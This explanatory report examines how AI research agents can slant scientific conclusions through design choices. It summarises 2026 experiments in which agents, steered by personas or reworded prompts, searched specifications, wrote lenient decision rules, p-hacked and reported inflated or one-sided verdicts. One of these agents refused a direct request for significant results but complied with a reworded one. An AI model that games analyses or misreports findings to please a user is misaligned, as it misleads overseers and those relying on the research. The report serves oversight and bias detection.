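# Detecting design-level bias when AI systems plan and run scientific experiments

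## How a study can mislead without a false number in it

An AI research agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out the steps of a study with tools such as a code interpreter. Given a question and some data, it can pick the sample, choose what to measure, fit the statistical models and write the report. An overseer then has to decide whether to rely on the result. The overseer may be a journal editor, a regulator, a company manager or the scientist who started the agent.

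Design-level bias is a slant in a study's conclusion that comes from the choice of question, sample, measure, comparison, analysis or decision rule, without any falsified results. It may be unintentional. It is harder to see than invented data or broken code, which overseers know to look for, because a study can be biased even when every figure in the report is correct and anyone who reruns the code can get the same figures.

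### How much research agents already do

Coding agents came into wide use only in early 2025. In February and March 2026, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Most respondents (81%) had tried generative AI in their research, and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% among public health researchers. The figures were probably too high for the time, because the sample was not representative: respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to Claude. They are also already dated, because the market is growing quickly. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), which cites the same survey, puts annualized spending on AI coding applications at $34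 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

AI companies are delegating more research work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the company's own researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may reflect better delegation as well as better agents. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the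 agents' research judgment.

"Finished" in these figures means that no human had to step in. The figures don't measure whether the agent's choices were even-handed, and a researcher who receives nearly six workdays of output every day will retrace few of those choices.

### Fabrication, error and chance

A fabricated number is one that no analysis produced, so an overseer can expose it by comparing the report with the code's output. A coding error makes the script perform a different analysis from the one the agent describes. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that using an agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all loud failures, where the script does not run or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones, where the script runs and returns a wrong value. An overseer can check even a silent error against a right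 answer, but a slanted choice of sample or measure often has no right answer to check against, because a competent colleague could defend the choice.

Even a perfectly designed study will sometimes give a false result by chance. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) distinguishes this from bias, which he defines as the combination of design, data, analysis and presentation factors that tend to produce findings where there should be none. Repeating a study with a larger sample tends to correct a chance error, but if the design is biased, the repeat gives the same bias with a smaller margin of error.

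### One study, seven places to lean

Suppose a school district asks an agent whether a new tutoring program raises test scores. (The study and its numbers are invented.) The district has run the program for a year, has records on every student, and hopes the answer is yes.

The agent first has to turn the question into an exact quantity to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. One candidate here is the average effect of offering a student the program, whether or not the student turns up. Another is the gap between students who completed the program and students who never had the offer. Suppose 1,000 students received the offer and 300 completed the program. On average, the 1,000 scored one point higher than students without the offer, and the 300 scored six points higher. Both figures are correct, and a report could announce a six-point gain "among participants" without making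 a false statement. But the six points include the effect of whatever kept those 300 students coming, such as motivation, helpful parents or good health.

The choice of sample can also mislead. Researchers routinely drop students who have no final test score. If struggling students in the program were more likely to skip the final test than those at other schools, this step removes a larger share of them from the program's results than from the other schools' results.

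The agent can measure the students' gains with the state examination or with the program's own end-of-unit quiz. The quiz will nearly always show the larger gain, because it covers what the tutors taught, in the format used in the tutoring. The agent can also choose the comparison group. One option is students who turned the tutoring down, but they probably differ from those who accepted it. Students who spent the same hours in ordinary extra lessons are a much stricter comparison, and of the two groups, only this one separates the effect of the tutoring from the effect of more teaching time.

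Randomly assigning students would fix only some of this. The 2026 literature review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* points out that funding and commercial interests can shape even a randomized trial's question, comparison group and outcomes before anyone enrols.

The choice of sample size can bias a study towards finding an effect or towards missing one. An agent that keeps adding students until the results look favourable is more likely to report a spurious gain. If an agent checks only forty students for a harmful side effect, such as falling attendance in other classes, it will probably report no significant harm whether or not there is any.

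In the analysis, the agent may compare year-end scores or gains since the autumn, adjust for family income or leave it out, and trim extreme scores or keep them. Finally, it needs a decision rule that states what result will count as "the program works". A rule that requires a gain in any one of mathematics, reading and science is easier to satisfy than one that requires a gain, large enough to justify the cost, in the average of all three.

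Each of these points is a fork, a place in a study with two or more defensible choices. One complete path through the forks of an analysis is a specification. Seven forks with two branches each give 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, specifications, and the reader of the finished report sees one. A human analyst with a deadline might try a handful. In experiments reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent fitted 100 candidate models and picked one to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

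### What searching does to a p-value

The usual guard against chance is the p-value, which is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the program had no effect. Many fields call a result "significant" when p is below 0.05. A significant result where no real effect exists is a false positive, and at this threshold one in twenty tests of a program with no effect will produce one. That rate holds for a single test that the researcher chose before looking at the data.

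Now let the agent test a useless program on twenty independent outcomes. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so all twenty find nothing with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Even if a program does nothing, an agent that reports only the outcome that "worked" therefore has about a 64% chance of having something to report. P-hacking is trying analyses until one gives a wanted result and then reporting that one.

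Real specifications overlap, which lowers the figure. Two analyses of the same students that differ only in whether they adjust for family income will usually agree, so the second adds little chance of a false positive. If all twenty analyses always agreed, the false-positive rate would be back at 5%. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated the range in between. With ten uncorrelated outcomes and no true effect, selective reporting produced a false positive roughly 40% of the time, as 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> predicts, and the rate fell as the correlation between outcomes rose. Larger samples did not lower the rate. They also stress that p-hacking need not be deliberate, because a researcher with several reasonable analyses to choose from can always find a convincing argument afterwards for the one that came out well.

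Even a single test can mislead if the researcher would have run a different one had the data looked different, a problem the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named the "garden of forking paths." Gunsilius and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a minimum-wage rise, notices that employment moved more among teenagers than among adults, and so tests the effect on teenagers. In the tutoring study, the agent might look at the averages for fourth and fifth grade and test only the grade with the bigger difference. If the program is useless and the grades are independent and alike in size and spread, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75%, nearly double the nominal 5%, even though the agent computed only one p-value and computed it correctly.

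*P-hacking and the garden of forking paths*, an online teaching chapter, discusses a psychology article which reported that ovulation made single women more likely to vote for Barack Obama in 2012 and married women more likely to vote for Mitt Romney. Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Aki Vehtari listed some of the analysis choices involved: which days count as peak fertility, whether a woman who lives with a partner counts as married, which cycles to exclude, and which interactions to examine. They argued that with so many choices available, pure noise would also have produced statistically significant comparisons.

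Ioannidis modeled how far this should lower a reader's trust. His model uses a quantity *u*, the share of otherwise negative analyses that are reported as findings because of bias. If half of 200 hypotheses are true and tests detect 80% of true effects, then without bias 80 true effects and 5 false ones reach significance, so 94% of the findings are true. If *u* is 0.10, a tenth of the remaining 115 analyses are also reported as findings, which adds 2 true findings and 9.5 false ones and lowers the share of true findings to 85%. That is tolerable, but it is generous to assume that half the hypotheses are true. If only one in ten is true, the same small bias lowers the share from 64% to 39%, so most of the reported findings are false.

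### Where an agent's slant could come from

Human researchers favor certain results for familiar reasons such as money, promotion, and attachment to a theory. Ioannidis counted such attachment as a source of bias even where no money is at stake. AI agents have four possible reasons to favor a result, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Deference to the user's wishes has the best experimental support. Developers train these systems to satisfy requests, so a system may report a finding that matches a hope or opinion the user mentioned. Miao and colleagues pulled agents toward opposing conclusions from the same data by adding only a short paragraph stating a prior belief to the agents' standing instructions. A user's hint is less explicit, though, so its effect may not be the same size.

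Models may also have learned to favour striking findings. The published literature they learn from favours positive results, and many of the people who rate their answers presumably do too. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data with no true effects and asked for a compelling finding. Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of the reports contained a significant result. The experiment provides stronger evidence of a slant than of its cause, because the request for a compelling finding could itself have encouraged such results.

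A model's default habits can bias a study even when the model isn't searching for a favourable result. Copies of one model share the same training, so they may keep making the same choice where an analysis could go several ways. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Gunsilius and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly settled on the same specification. If that specification is biased, every copy that uses it will share the bias, and ten runs that agree are little better evidence than one. Anthropic raises the same concern about whole disciplines, whose picture of society could come to reflect the analytical choices of one family of models. These habits are easy to observe, but whether a given habit biases a given conclusion has to be established case by case.

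The last candidate is a stable preference for one conclusion that the agent has without any instruction supplying it. An agent might have such a preference when it assesses a safety test that its own model family has failed. This candidate has the least evidence. Experiments that insert a belief or ask for a compelling result cannot test it, because they supply the motive themselves. It remains an open hypothesis, and a neutral prompt would not remove such a preference.

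### What the overseer has to work with

How much of this an overseer can detect depends on what the agent's operator hands over.

| In hand | What the overseer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The report | Judge whether the design it describes fits the question |
| The code | Compare the described analysis with the one the script performs |
| The full log of the run | See which analyses the agent tried and dropped, and in what order |
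| The data | Rerun the reported analysis and try other specifications |
| The agent itself, with its original prompt and tools | Repeat the study on altered data and watch whether the choices change |

The items at the top of the table are much easier to obtain than the rest. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems, most of them built for computational research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

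That gap matters because selective searching is hard to spot in a final report but easy to see in a complete log. But even a complete log shows only a single, well-executed test for the agent that glanced at two grades and tested one. It doesn't show which test the agent would have run had the other grade looked better. An overseer with the same model version, prompt and tools can investigate further by returning the agent to its state before it saw the data, which is impossible with a human analyst.

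## What experiments show about AI agents steering conclusions

To measure how much a motive can change an agent's conclusions, researchers give agents the same data and question, vary the belief or instruction in the prompt, and compare the reports. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. Two of them used the same question about immigration, taken from an earlier study of human researchers, and got different answers. The researchers in that earlier study worked without AI, and their conclusions varied widely.

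### The human baseline

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022), 73 research teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams' written conclusions also did not closely follow their own estimates. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), the share of test results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

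The 2022 study found that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the spread. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reexamined the results of 71 of the teams and found a link with the researchers' views on immigration. Before the analysis, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Pro-immigration teams reported an average effect of 0.014 and anti-immigration teams one of −0.019, a gap of 0.033. Adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size widened the gap to 0.085. Combinations of five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. One was whether to measure immigration as a stock (the foreign-born share of the population) or as a flow (net migration per year).

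Borjas and Breznau argue that the original study missed the effect of politics on results because its regression held the teams' specification choices constant. If politics influences results through those choices, then comparing only teams that made the same choices removes the effect.

Other researchers dispute the finding. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but traced the result to how the original paper coded its variables. The coding effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once those points were restored. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that their conclusions stand.

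Alternative analyses give conflicting results on whether the researchers' ideology affected their estimates. Borjas and Breznau found a significant ideology effect in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient significance threshold of 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of their 84 models, according to the newsletter post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. The 883 models recombine Borjas and Breznau's own specifications, while the 84 also try other ways of coding disciplines and weighting teams. Only nine of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration, so the result can depend on a few teams. It is well established that the human teams' estimates varied widely, but not that this variation was linked to the researchers' politics.

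Cause and effect would be hard to separate even in a larger sample of those researchers, because nobody assigned them their politics. With an AI agent, experimenters can assign a belief, run the agent twenty times, and then run it again with the opposite belief.

### Opposing beliefs, the same data

Miao and colleagues wrote a pair of opposing personas for each of four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether drinking coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria influences body mass index. A persona is a short instruction that gives an agent a prior belief or an attitude toward the hypothesis. One immigration persona gave the agent the belief that immigration undermines public support for redistribution, and the other gave it the belief that immigration does not undermine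 support and may even increase it. Both ended with the same directive to analyze the data rigorously, and neither specified a particular result.

Twenty agents per persona then worked on each question independently. The main experiment used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results available, and then chose one of the 100 models as its headline finding. The published comparisons cover the 137 of 160 reports that passed an AI review for major methodological errors.

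On all four questions, the conclusions moved toward the assigned belief. In the immigration study, the two personas' average estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap among human teams.

That percentage is less reliable than it looks. The human figure comes from 42 of Breznau's teams, which Miao and colleagues labeled "anti-immigration" if they had expected immigration to weaken the welfare state and "pro-immigration" if they had not. Borjas and Breznau instead measured whether researchers wanted less immigration, and a researcher can expect immigration to weaken the welfare state without wanting less of it. The units may also differ. Miao's agents had to report the change in the probability of supporting a program for each percentage point of immigration, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human estimates as standardized, which would put them on another scale.

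Z-statistics avoid the problem of units. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 counts as significant. The gap in Z-statistics was 5.7 between the opposing personas and 0.6 between the human groups. The agents' findings therefore differed much more in apparent statistical certainty than the humans' did, regardless of how effect sizes should be compared.

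To find out how much of the gap depended on a real pattern in the data, Miao and colleagues also ran the experiment on placebo data, in which the effect under study is absent. They shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which left the survey answers intact but broke their link with immigration. The personas still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, or 40% of the gap on real data. A shuffled dataset still contains accidental correlations, and an agent that fits 100 models will find some of them. The larger gap on real data suggests that agents also exploited real differences between measures, since the effect of immigration can look different when it is measured as a stock rather than a flow.

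### Where the belief enters

Because the agents saved every model, the experiment could show how a belief affected the results at each stage of the analysis, which the study of human teams could not. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap grew from round to round, then widened again when the agents chose which model to report, because the reported model agreed more with an agent's persona than the agent's average model from round ten did.

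Miao and colleagues use "exploration" for the growth in the gap between agents' estimates from the first round to the tenth, and "selection" for the further increase in the models the agents report. Suppose two agents studying tutoring, one hopeful and one skeptical, start with the same average estimate, differ by two points in round ten, and report headline results five points apart. Exploration contributes two points and selection three. In the real experiment, both contributed substantially on every question.

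The agents' statistical models tended to give negative estimates when they used immigration stocks and positive estimates when they used flows. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Researchers use both measures, so neither choice would look unusual in a report.

The agents' notes contain a similar asymmetry. Two agents with opposing personas ran nearly the same simple regression, and each got a small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries were probably distorting the estimate, and planned to adjust for them in the next round. That concern was reasonable, but an agent that raises it only about unwelcome results will end up with a biased set of models.

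The gap persisted when Miao and colleagues switched to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4. It also persisted when they required every agent to estimate the same estimand, the effect of immigrant stock on one composite measure of welfare support. Fixing the estimand therefore does not remove the problem, because an agent can still choose the sample, the adjustments and the statistical method.

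The experiment did more than mention a belief, though. The personas included instructions for agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible. The task instructions reminded each agent of its perspective at the start of every round and required it to vary its methods widely and name a single winner.

### Holding a belief and looking for support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, separated having an expectation from setting out to confirm it. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The agents worked on three datasets:

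- records of soccer matches, to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin
- a randomized trial of programmers, to test whether AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer
- a long-running US election survey, to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely

Every agent received a fixed estimand and one of five personas. The first was neutral, the second thought the hypothesis implausible, and the third thought it plausible. The fourth was told to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis, within conventional practice, and the fifth was explicitly encouraged to p-hack.

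Agents with the p-hacking persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents with the skeptical persona, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 points on the programming trial. Most of that gap came from the instructions to search. Merely expecting the hypothesis to be true rather than false made a modest difference.

The size of the jump needs careful interpretation because the two confirmation-seeking personas replaced the standard instructions instead of adding to them, and they told the agent to treat the task as an exploratory search for the strongest evidence. An agent that then reported strong evidence was largely following instructions. The experiment shows that such instructions work, even on data where a neutral agent would often reach the opposite conclusion.

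A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and passed 3,303 runs (67%). It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the neutral and belief-only personas, compared with 53% and 57% under the two personas that searched for support. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the difference between personas but did not eliminate it. The auditor had access to every tool call and intermediate result, which many overseers lack.

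Bertran and colleagues told their agents to look for support. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would yield to less elaborate pressure. Two coding agents reanalyzed data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) summarize the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompting, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when the request was worded differently, both agents searched through specifications and reported inflated estimates. The estimates were more inflated when the research design left more choices open.

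An agent's refusal of a crude request is weak evidence of how it will treat a subtler one. An overseer who searches the prompts for words such as "significant" could miss the instruction that steered the agent.

### Estimates and verdicts

A study can also mislead after its estimates have been computed. Alizadeh and colleagues divide an analysis into two layers. The design layer contains the choices that produce the estimates, such as the measure, the sample and the statistical model. The verdict layer turns those estimates into a claim about the hypothesis, ideally by a decision rule such as "the hypothesis is supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant." Design-level bias includes slanted decision rules, so it can enter at either layer.

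They tested both layers on Breznau's immigration question, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent did twenty runs under each of three prompts. The first contained only the task. The second added a belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and a preference for tougher immigration laws. The third contained an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, ran the analysis and wrote a conclusion without human involvement.

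The stated belief changed some of the agents' methods but had no detectable effect on their estimates. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents, slightly away from the assigned belief. Verdicts in favor of the hypothesis rose from two to five out of twenty runs for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex.

Under the instruction to select supporting results, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates changed far less, with the share that were negative and significant rising from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the range of chance. Codex's verdicts barely changed, with five supportive instead of three. An overseer who compared only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect on either agent.

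Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the flip mainly to missing decision rules. Under the plain prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule. Under the instruction to find support, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in a supportive verdict.

The counts also show that missing rules cannot be the whole explanation. Eighteen runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have supported it. Under the plain prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A decision rule offers little protection if the agent writes it already knowing the desired answer. Here the agent wrote the rules after reading the instruction to find support, and some were easier to satisfy. Only two plans required a certain number of significant outcomes, down from six under the plain prompt. One run called the hypothesis supported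 because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant.

Balani and Panda isolated the verdict layer more completely by giving a language model a finished summary of statistical results and asking what the results showed. The four summaries they used described a genuine effect, an apparent effect that was due to response length, a well-powered null result, and a null result from a sample too small to be conclusive. Four prompts ranged from a neutral request to demands for harsh criticism or for the strongest positive case. A second model judged each of the 480 responses against the correct interpretation.

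With a neutral prompt, the model misread the genuine effect in none of 30 responses. When the prompt demanded harsh criticism, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30. When the prompt demanded a positive case for the small, inconclusive sample, all 30 responses contained an error of substance. The model usually declined to claim an effect, which was the error the prompt invited, but it described the null result as trustworthy when the study was too small to establish one. The model made no errors of substance under any prompt when response length explained the apparent effect, perhaps because the summary stated plainly that the effect had failed a robustness check.

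The results were invented, and an AI judge decided what counted as an error. Still, the experiment shows that bias does not always favor positive findings. If a manager asks an agent to be ruthless about an unwelcome safety result, the agent may dismiss a real effect without justification.

### Why two studies of the same question disagree

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief changed agents' estimates of the effect of immigration, while Alizadeh and colleagues found that it did not. Both teams drew on the same survey program, but their experiments differed in several ways.

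| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7; GPT-5.5 |
| Comparison | Anti-immigration against pro-immigration persona | Anti-immigration persona against no persona |
| Statement of the belief | In the system prompt, with a reminder every round | At the start of the prompt |
| Statistical models per run | 100, in ten compulsory rounds | About 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex under the plain prompt |
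| Estimate compared | The one the agent chose to report | The average of all estimates in the run |

The two groups may disagree because the newer models are harder to sway. Neither group ran the other's models, so this can't be ruled out. The choice of company does not explain the disagreement, because each group got the same answer from an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

The number of models an agent fits probably matters, since the gap in Miao's experiment was close to zero after ten models and grew with each round. Codex fitted about 18 models per run and may have stopped before a belief could have much influence. This explains Claude Code's result less well, because Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, as many as Miao's agents had after five rounds.

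Averaging all the estimates in a run also hides selection, because the average hardly changes if an agent fits 50 models and highlights the most convenient one. It does not hide exploration, which showed up in the round-by-round averages of Miao's agents. If Alizadeh's agents had been highlighting convenient results, their verdicts should have changed. But those verdicts are weak evidence either way, because with twenty runs per condition, Claude Code's rise from two to five supportive verdicts is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 38.

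The choice of personas may also explain the difference. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Claude Code's significant estimates were already mostly negative without a persona, so an anti-immigration belief pushed the agent toward results it already tended to produce. A pro-immigration persona might have moved the estimates more, but Alizadeh and colleagues did not test one.

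The experiment by Bertran and colleagues also compared opposing beliefs and had each agent report one primary estimate, but belief alone made only a modest difference. Opposing personas and a single headline result are therefore probably not enough to produce a gap like Miao's. Bertran's agents also had a fixed estimand, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because Miao's gap persisted when the estimand was fixed. The remaining distinctive feature of Miao's experiment is its long compulsory search, with a reminder of the belief before every round.

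That is the most likely explanation, but it rests on comparing experiments that used different models, questions and outcome measures. Researchers could test it directly by running Miao's procedure on one model and removing the reminders, the required rounds and the forced choice one at a time. If the explanation is right, the risk depends heavily on how the operator sets up the agent. A passing remark about the hoped-for result would matter little in a short analysis, but more in an automated loop that repeats the user's goal at every step and keeps asking for improvements.

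### What an assigned belief cannot reveal

All of these experiments put the motive in the prompt, so they cannot show how often agents slant a study when nobody has suggested an answer. An agent given a persona may also just be role-playing.

A gap between personas also doesn't measure an agent's baseline bias, because subtracting one persona's average from the other's cancels any bias they share, including bias from the model's training. Suppose the true effect is zero. If one persona reports +0.01 and the other −0.01, the gap is 0.02 and the agent has no baseline bias. If they report +0.05 and +0.03, the gap is still 0.02, but both estimates are too high.

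Runs without a persona are more informative about such a lean but hard to interpret on real data. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, 19.3% of Claude Code's estimates under the plain prompt were negative and significant, and only 3.8% were positive and significant. For a sample of 20 human teams, the figures were 22.1% and 19.4%. Claude Code may lean against positive findings on this question. Its choice of countries may also have shaped the result, since half its runs used the same narrow set of 13, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Or it may have analyzed the data better than the humans did. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social programs, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

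The percentages also apply only to the specific agent versions tested. Alizadeh and colleagues gave two agents the same biased prompt and found essentially no correlation between the changes each made to its methods. Claude Code mostly widened its sample of countries, while Codex mostly added complexity to its statistical models. Testing one agent is therefore a poor guide to how another will behave, even when both are current.

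Newer model versions may also behave differently. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that updates to language models limit exact replication of their work. Bertran and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Miao and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6, and Gunsilius and colleagues, also publishing in 2026, tested Sonnet 5.5. To find out how easily an agent shifts its conclusions toward what its user hopes to find, an overseer has to test the version that did the study, with the same prompt and search budget.

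## Preregistration of the hypothesis and analysis

In the experiments on assigned beliefs, the agents could change their methods after seeing results. Preregistration takes away that opportunity by having the researcher file a time-stamped record of the hypothesis, design and analysis before anyone can know the results. An overseer can then use the record to tell which choices the results could have influenced. Clinical researchers have long worked this way. Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries.

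Agents need stricter preregistration than people do, because they can search through analyses in less time than most people need to write a good plan.

### Who writes the plan and what goes into it

The agent can draft the plan. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a system for agents that analyze brain scans, in which a language model turns the research question into a machine-readable plan. A program checks that the plan has all the required fields and locks it. Fixed code reads the outcome data and fits the models only after the plan is locked. The language model receives the results only to write them up, and a further check discards any number in its draft that differs from the code's output.

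Somebody other than the agent should still set the estimand and the decision rule. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Codex to find support for a hypothesis, five of its 20 runs used a rule that either of two results could satisfy, up from one run under the plain prompt. Preregistering such a rule would not make it fairer. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a neuroimaging platform that leaves these decisions to a human researcher, who specifies the question, the admissible analyses and the required checks, and approves the plan before the agent runs anything.

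For the invented tutoring study, a complete plan might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Offering the program raises mathematics scores |
| Estimand | Average effect of the offer, whether or not students attend, compared with an offer of the same hours of ordinary extra lessons |
| Sample | All fourth and fifth graders enrolled on October 1 who received either offer |
| Exclusions | Only students who left the district before May; the script estimates missing May scores from the previous year's score, grade and school |
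| Outcome | Scale score on the state mathematics examination in May |
| Model | Linear regression of the May score on the offer, adjusting for the previous year's score, grade and family income |
| Stopping rule | One analysis of last year's complete records, with no later students added |
| Decision rule | "Works" if the estimate is at least 2 points and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero; "no useful effect" if the whole interval lies below 2 points; otherwise "inconclusive" |

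The outcome entry in the table allows only one outcome. If the entry were just "student achievement", the agent could choose mathematics, reading or science, on the state examination or the program's own quiz, and use either the year-end score or the gain since the autumn. That makes 12 possible outcomes, all consistent with the plan.

Agents often leave out the decision rule. Under the plain prompt, none of the 20 plans that Codex wrote for Alizadeh and colleagues contained one.

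### Locking the plan before the agent sees the data

The usual way to lock a file is to record its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so anyone who holds the original hash can detect a later edit. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run long experiments they cannot undo, the run could not start unless the hashes of all 167 locked files matched. Those files did not include the preregistration documents. The researchers recorded the hashes of those documents afterwards, from a version they had uploaded before the run.

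A hash doesn't prove when somebody wrote the file. An operator could run the study first, then write a plan to match, hash it and backdate it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), a study of the notes that agents write for their successors, calls its hashed plan "pre-specified" rather than preregistered because the plan had not been filed with a public registry, and adds that no third party certified the plan's times. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, required a plan to be permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, stored with a third party and possible to find without ambiguity. If a study is confidential, the operator can send the plan to the overseer, whose own records will show when it arrived.

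The agent must also have no access to the outcome data until its plan is locked. Alizadeh and colleagues had their agents write a plan as part of each run, but the survey data was already in the agents' working directory, so a written plan is no proof that the agent hadn't looked at the data first. It is safer to give the agent the codebook, which lists the variables and their definitions, and to keep the outcome values on a machine it cannot reach until the data holder has received the plan.

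Preregistration is easier with simulated experiments, because the data do not exist until someone runs the simulator with a particular random seed. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study with AI agents as research assistants, the researchers preregistered and hashed every experiment before opening its seeds. They also tested each analysis script on cases with known answers before running it on the results. Well-known public datasets are harder to protect, because the underlying model may have learned the published findings in training even if nobody gives the agent the file.

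### Comparing the plan with the finished study

A preregistered plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the study, and reviewers often don't. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of medical journal reviewers in which only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry information in the previous two years.

Their own tool, RegCheck, speeds up the comparison. The user picks the items to compare, such as the primary outcome or the exclusions. For each item, the software retrieves the most relevant passages from the plan and the paper, and a language model judges whether they match. The user sees the quoted passages next to the judgment and can overrule it.

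Cummins and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an invented diabetes trial. The trial's plan lists the change in a blood-sugar measure as the primary outcome, but its paper reports the share of patients who ended below a cutoff. The kidney-function threshold for excluding patients is 30 in the plan and 45 in the paper. A busy reviewer could miss both changes. The tool also flags that the trial enrolled 212 patients instead of the planned 300, which the paper attributes to slow recruitment, so a person still has to decide which deviations matter.

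When an agent runs a study, the comparison with the plan has to include the code, because a script can depart from the plan even when the report describes the plan accurately. One Brain Researcher project tested whether people with schizophrenia differ from others more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted every significant result as support, even when the difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. This made support for the hypothesis look almost universal. The platform's automated review missed the error, but a human reviewer found it by inspecting the code and outputs. After the correction, Chen and colleagues found that only 12 of 24 comparisons favored the hypothesis.

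### Evidence from human research

Evidence from human research is mixed on whether preregistration reduces p-hacking. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. They compared how many fell just above the significance threshold with how many fell just below it. A surplus just above suggests that researchers or journals selected for significance.

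Registration alone made no detectable difference. In economics, a registration can be a short form with little detail, and only 44 of the 83 registered articles had a full pre-analysis plan. In those 44, the share of borderline results that were significant at the 5% level was about 10 percentage points lower than in registered articles without a plan.

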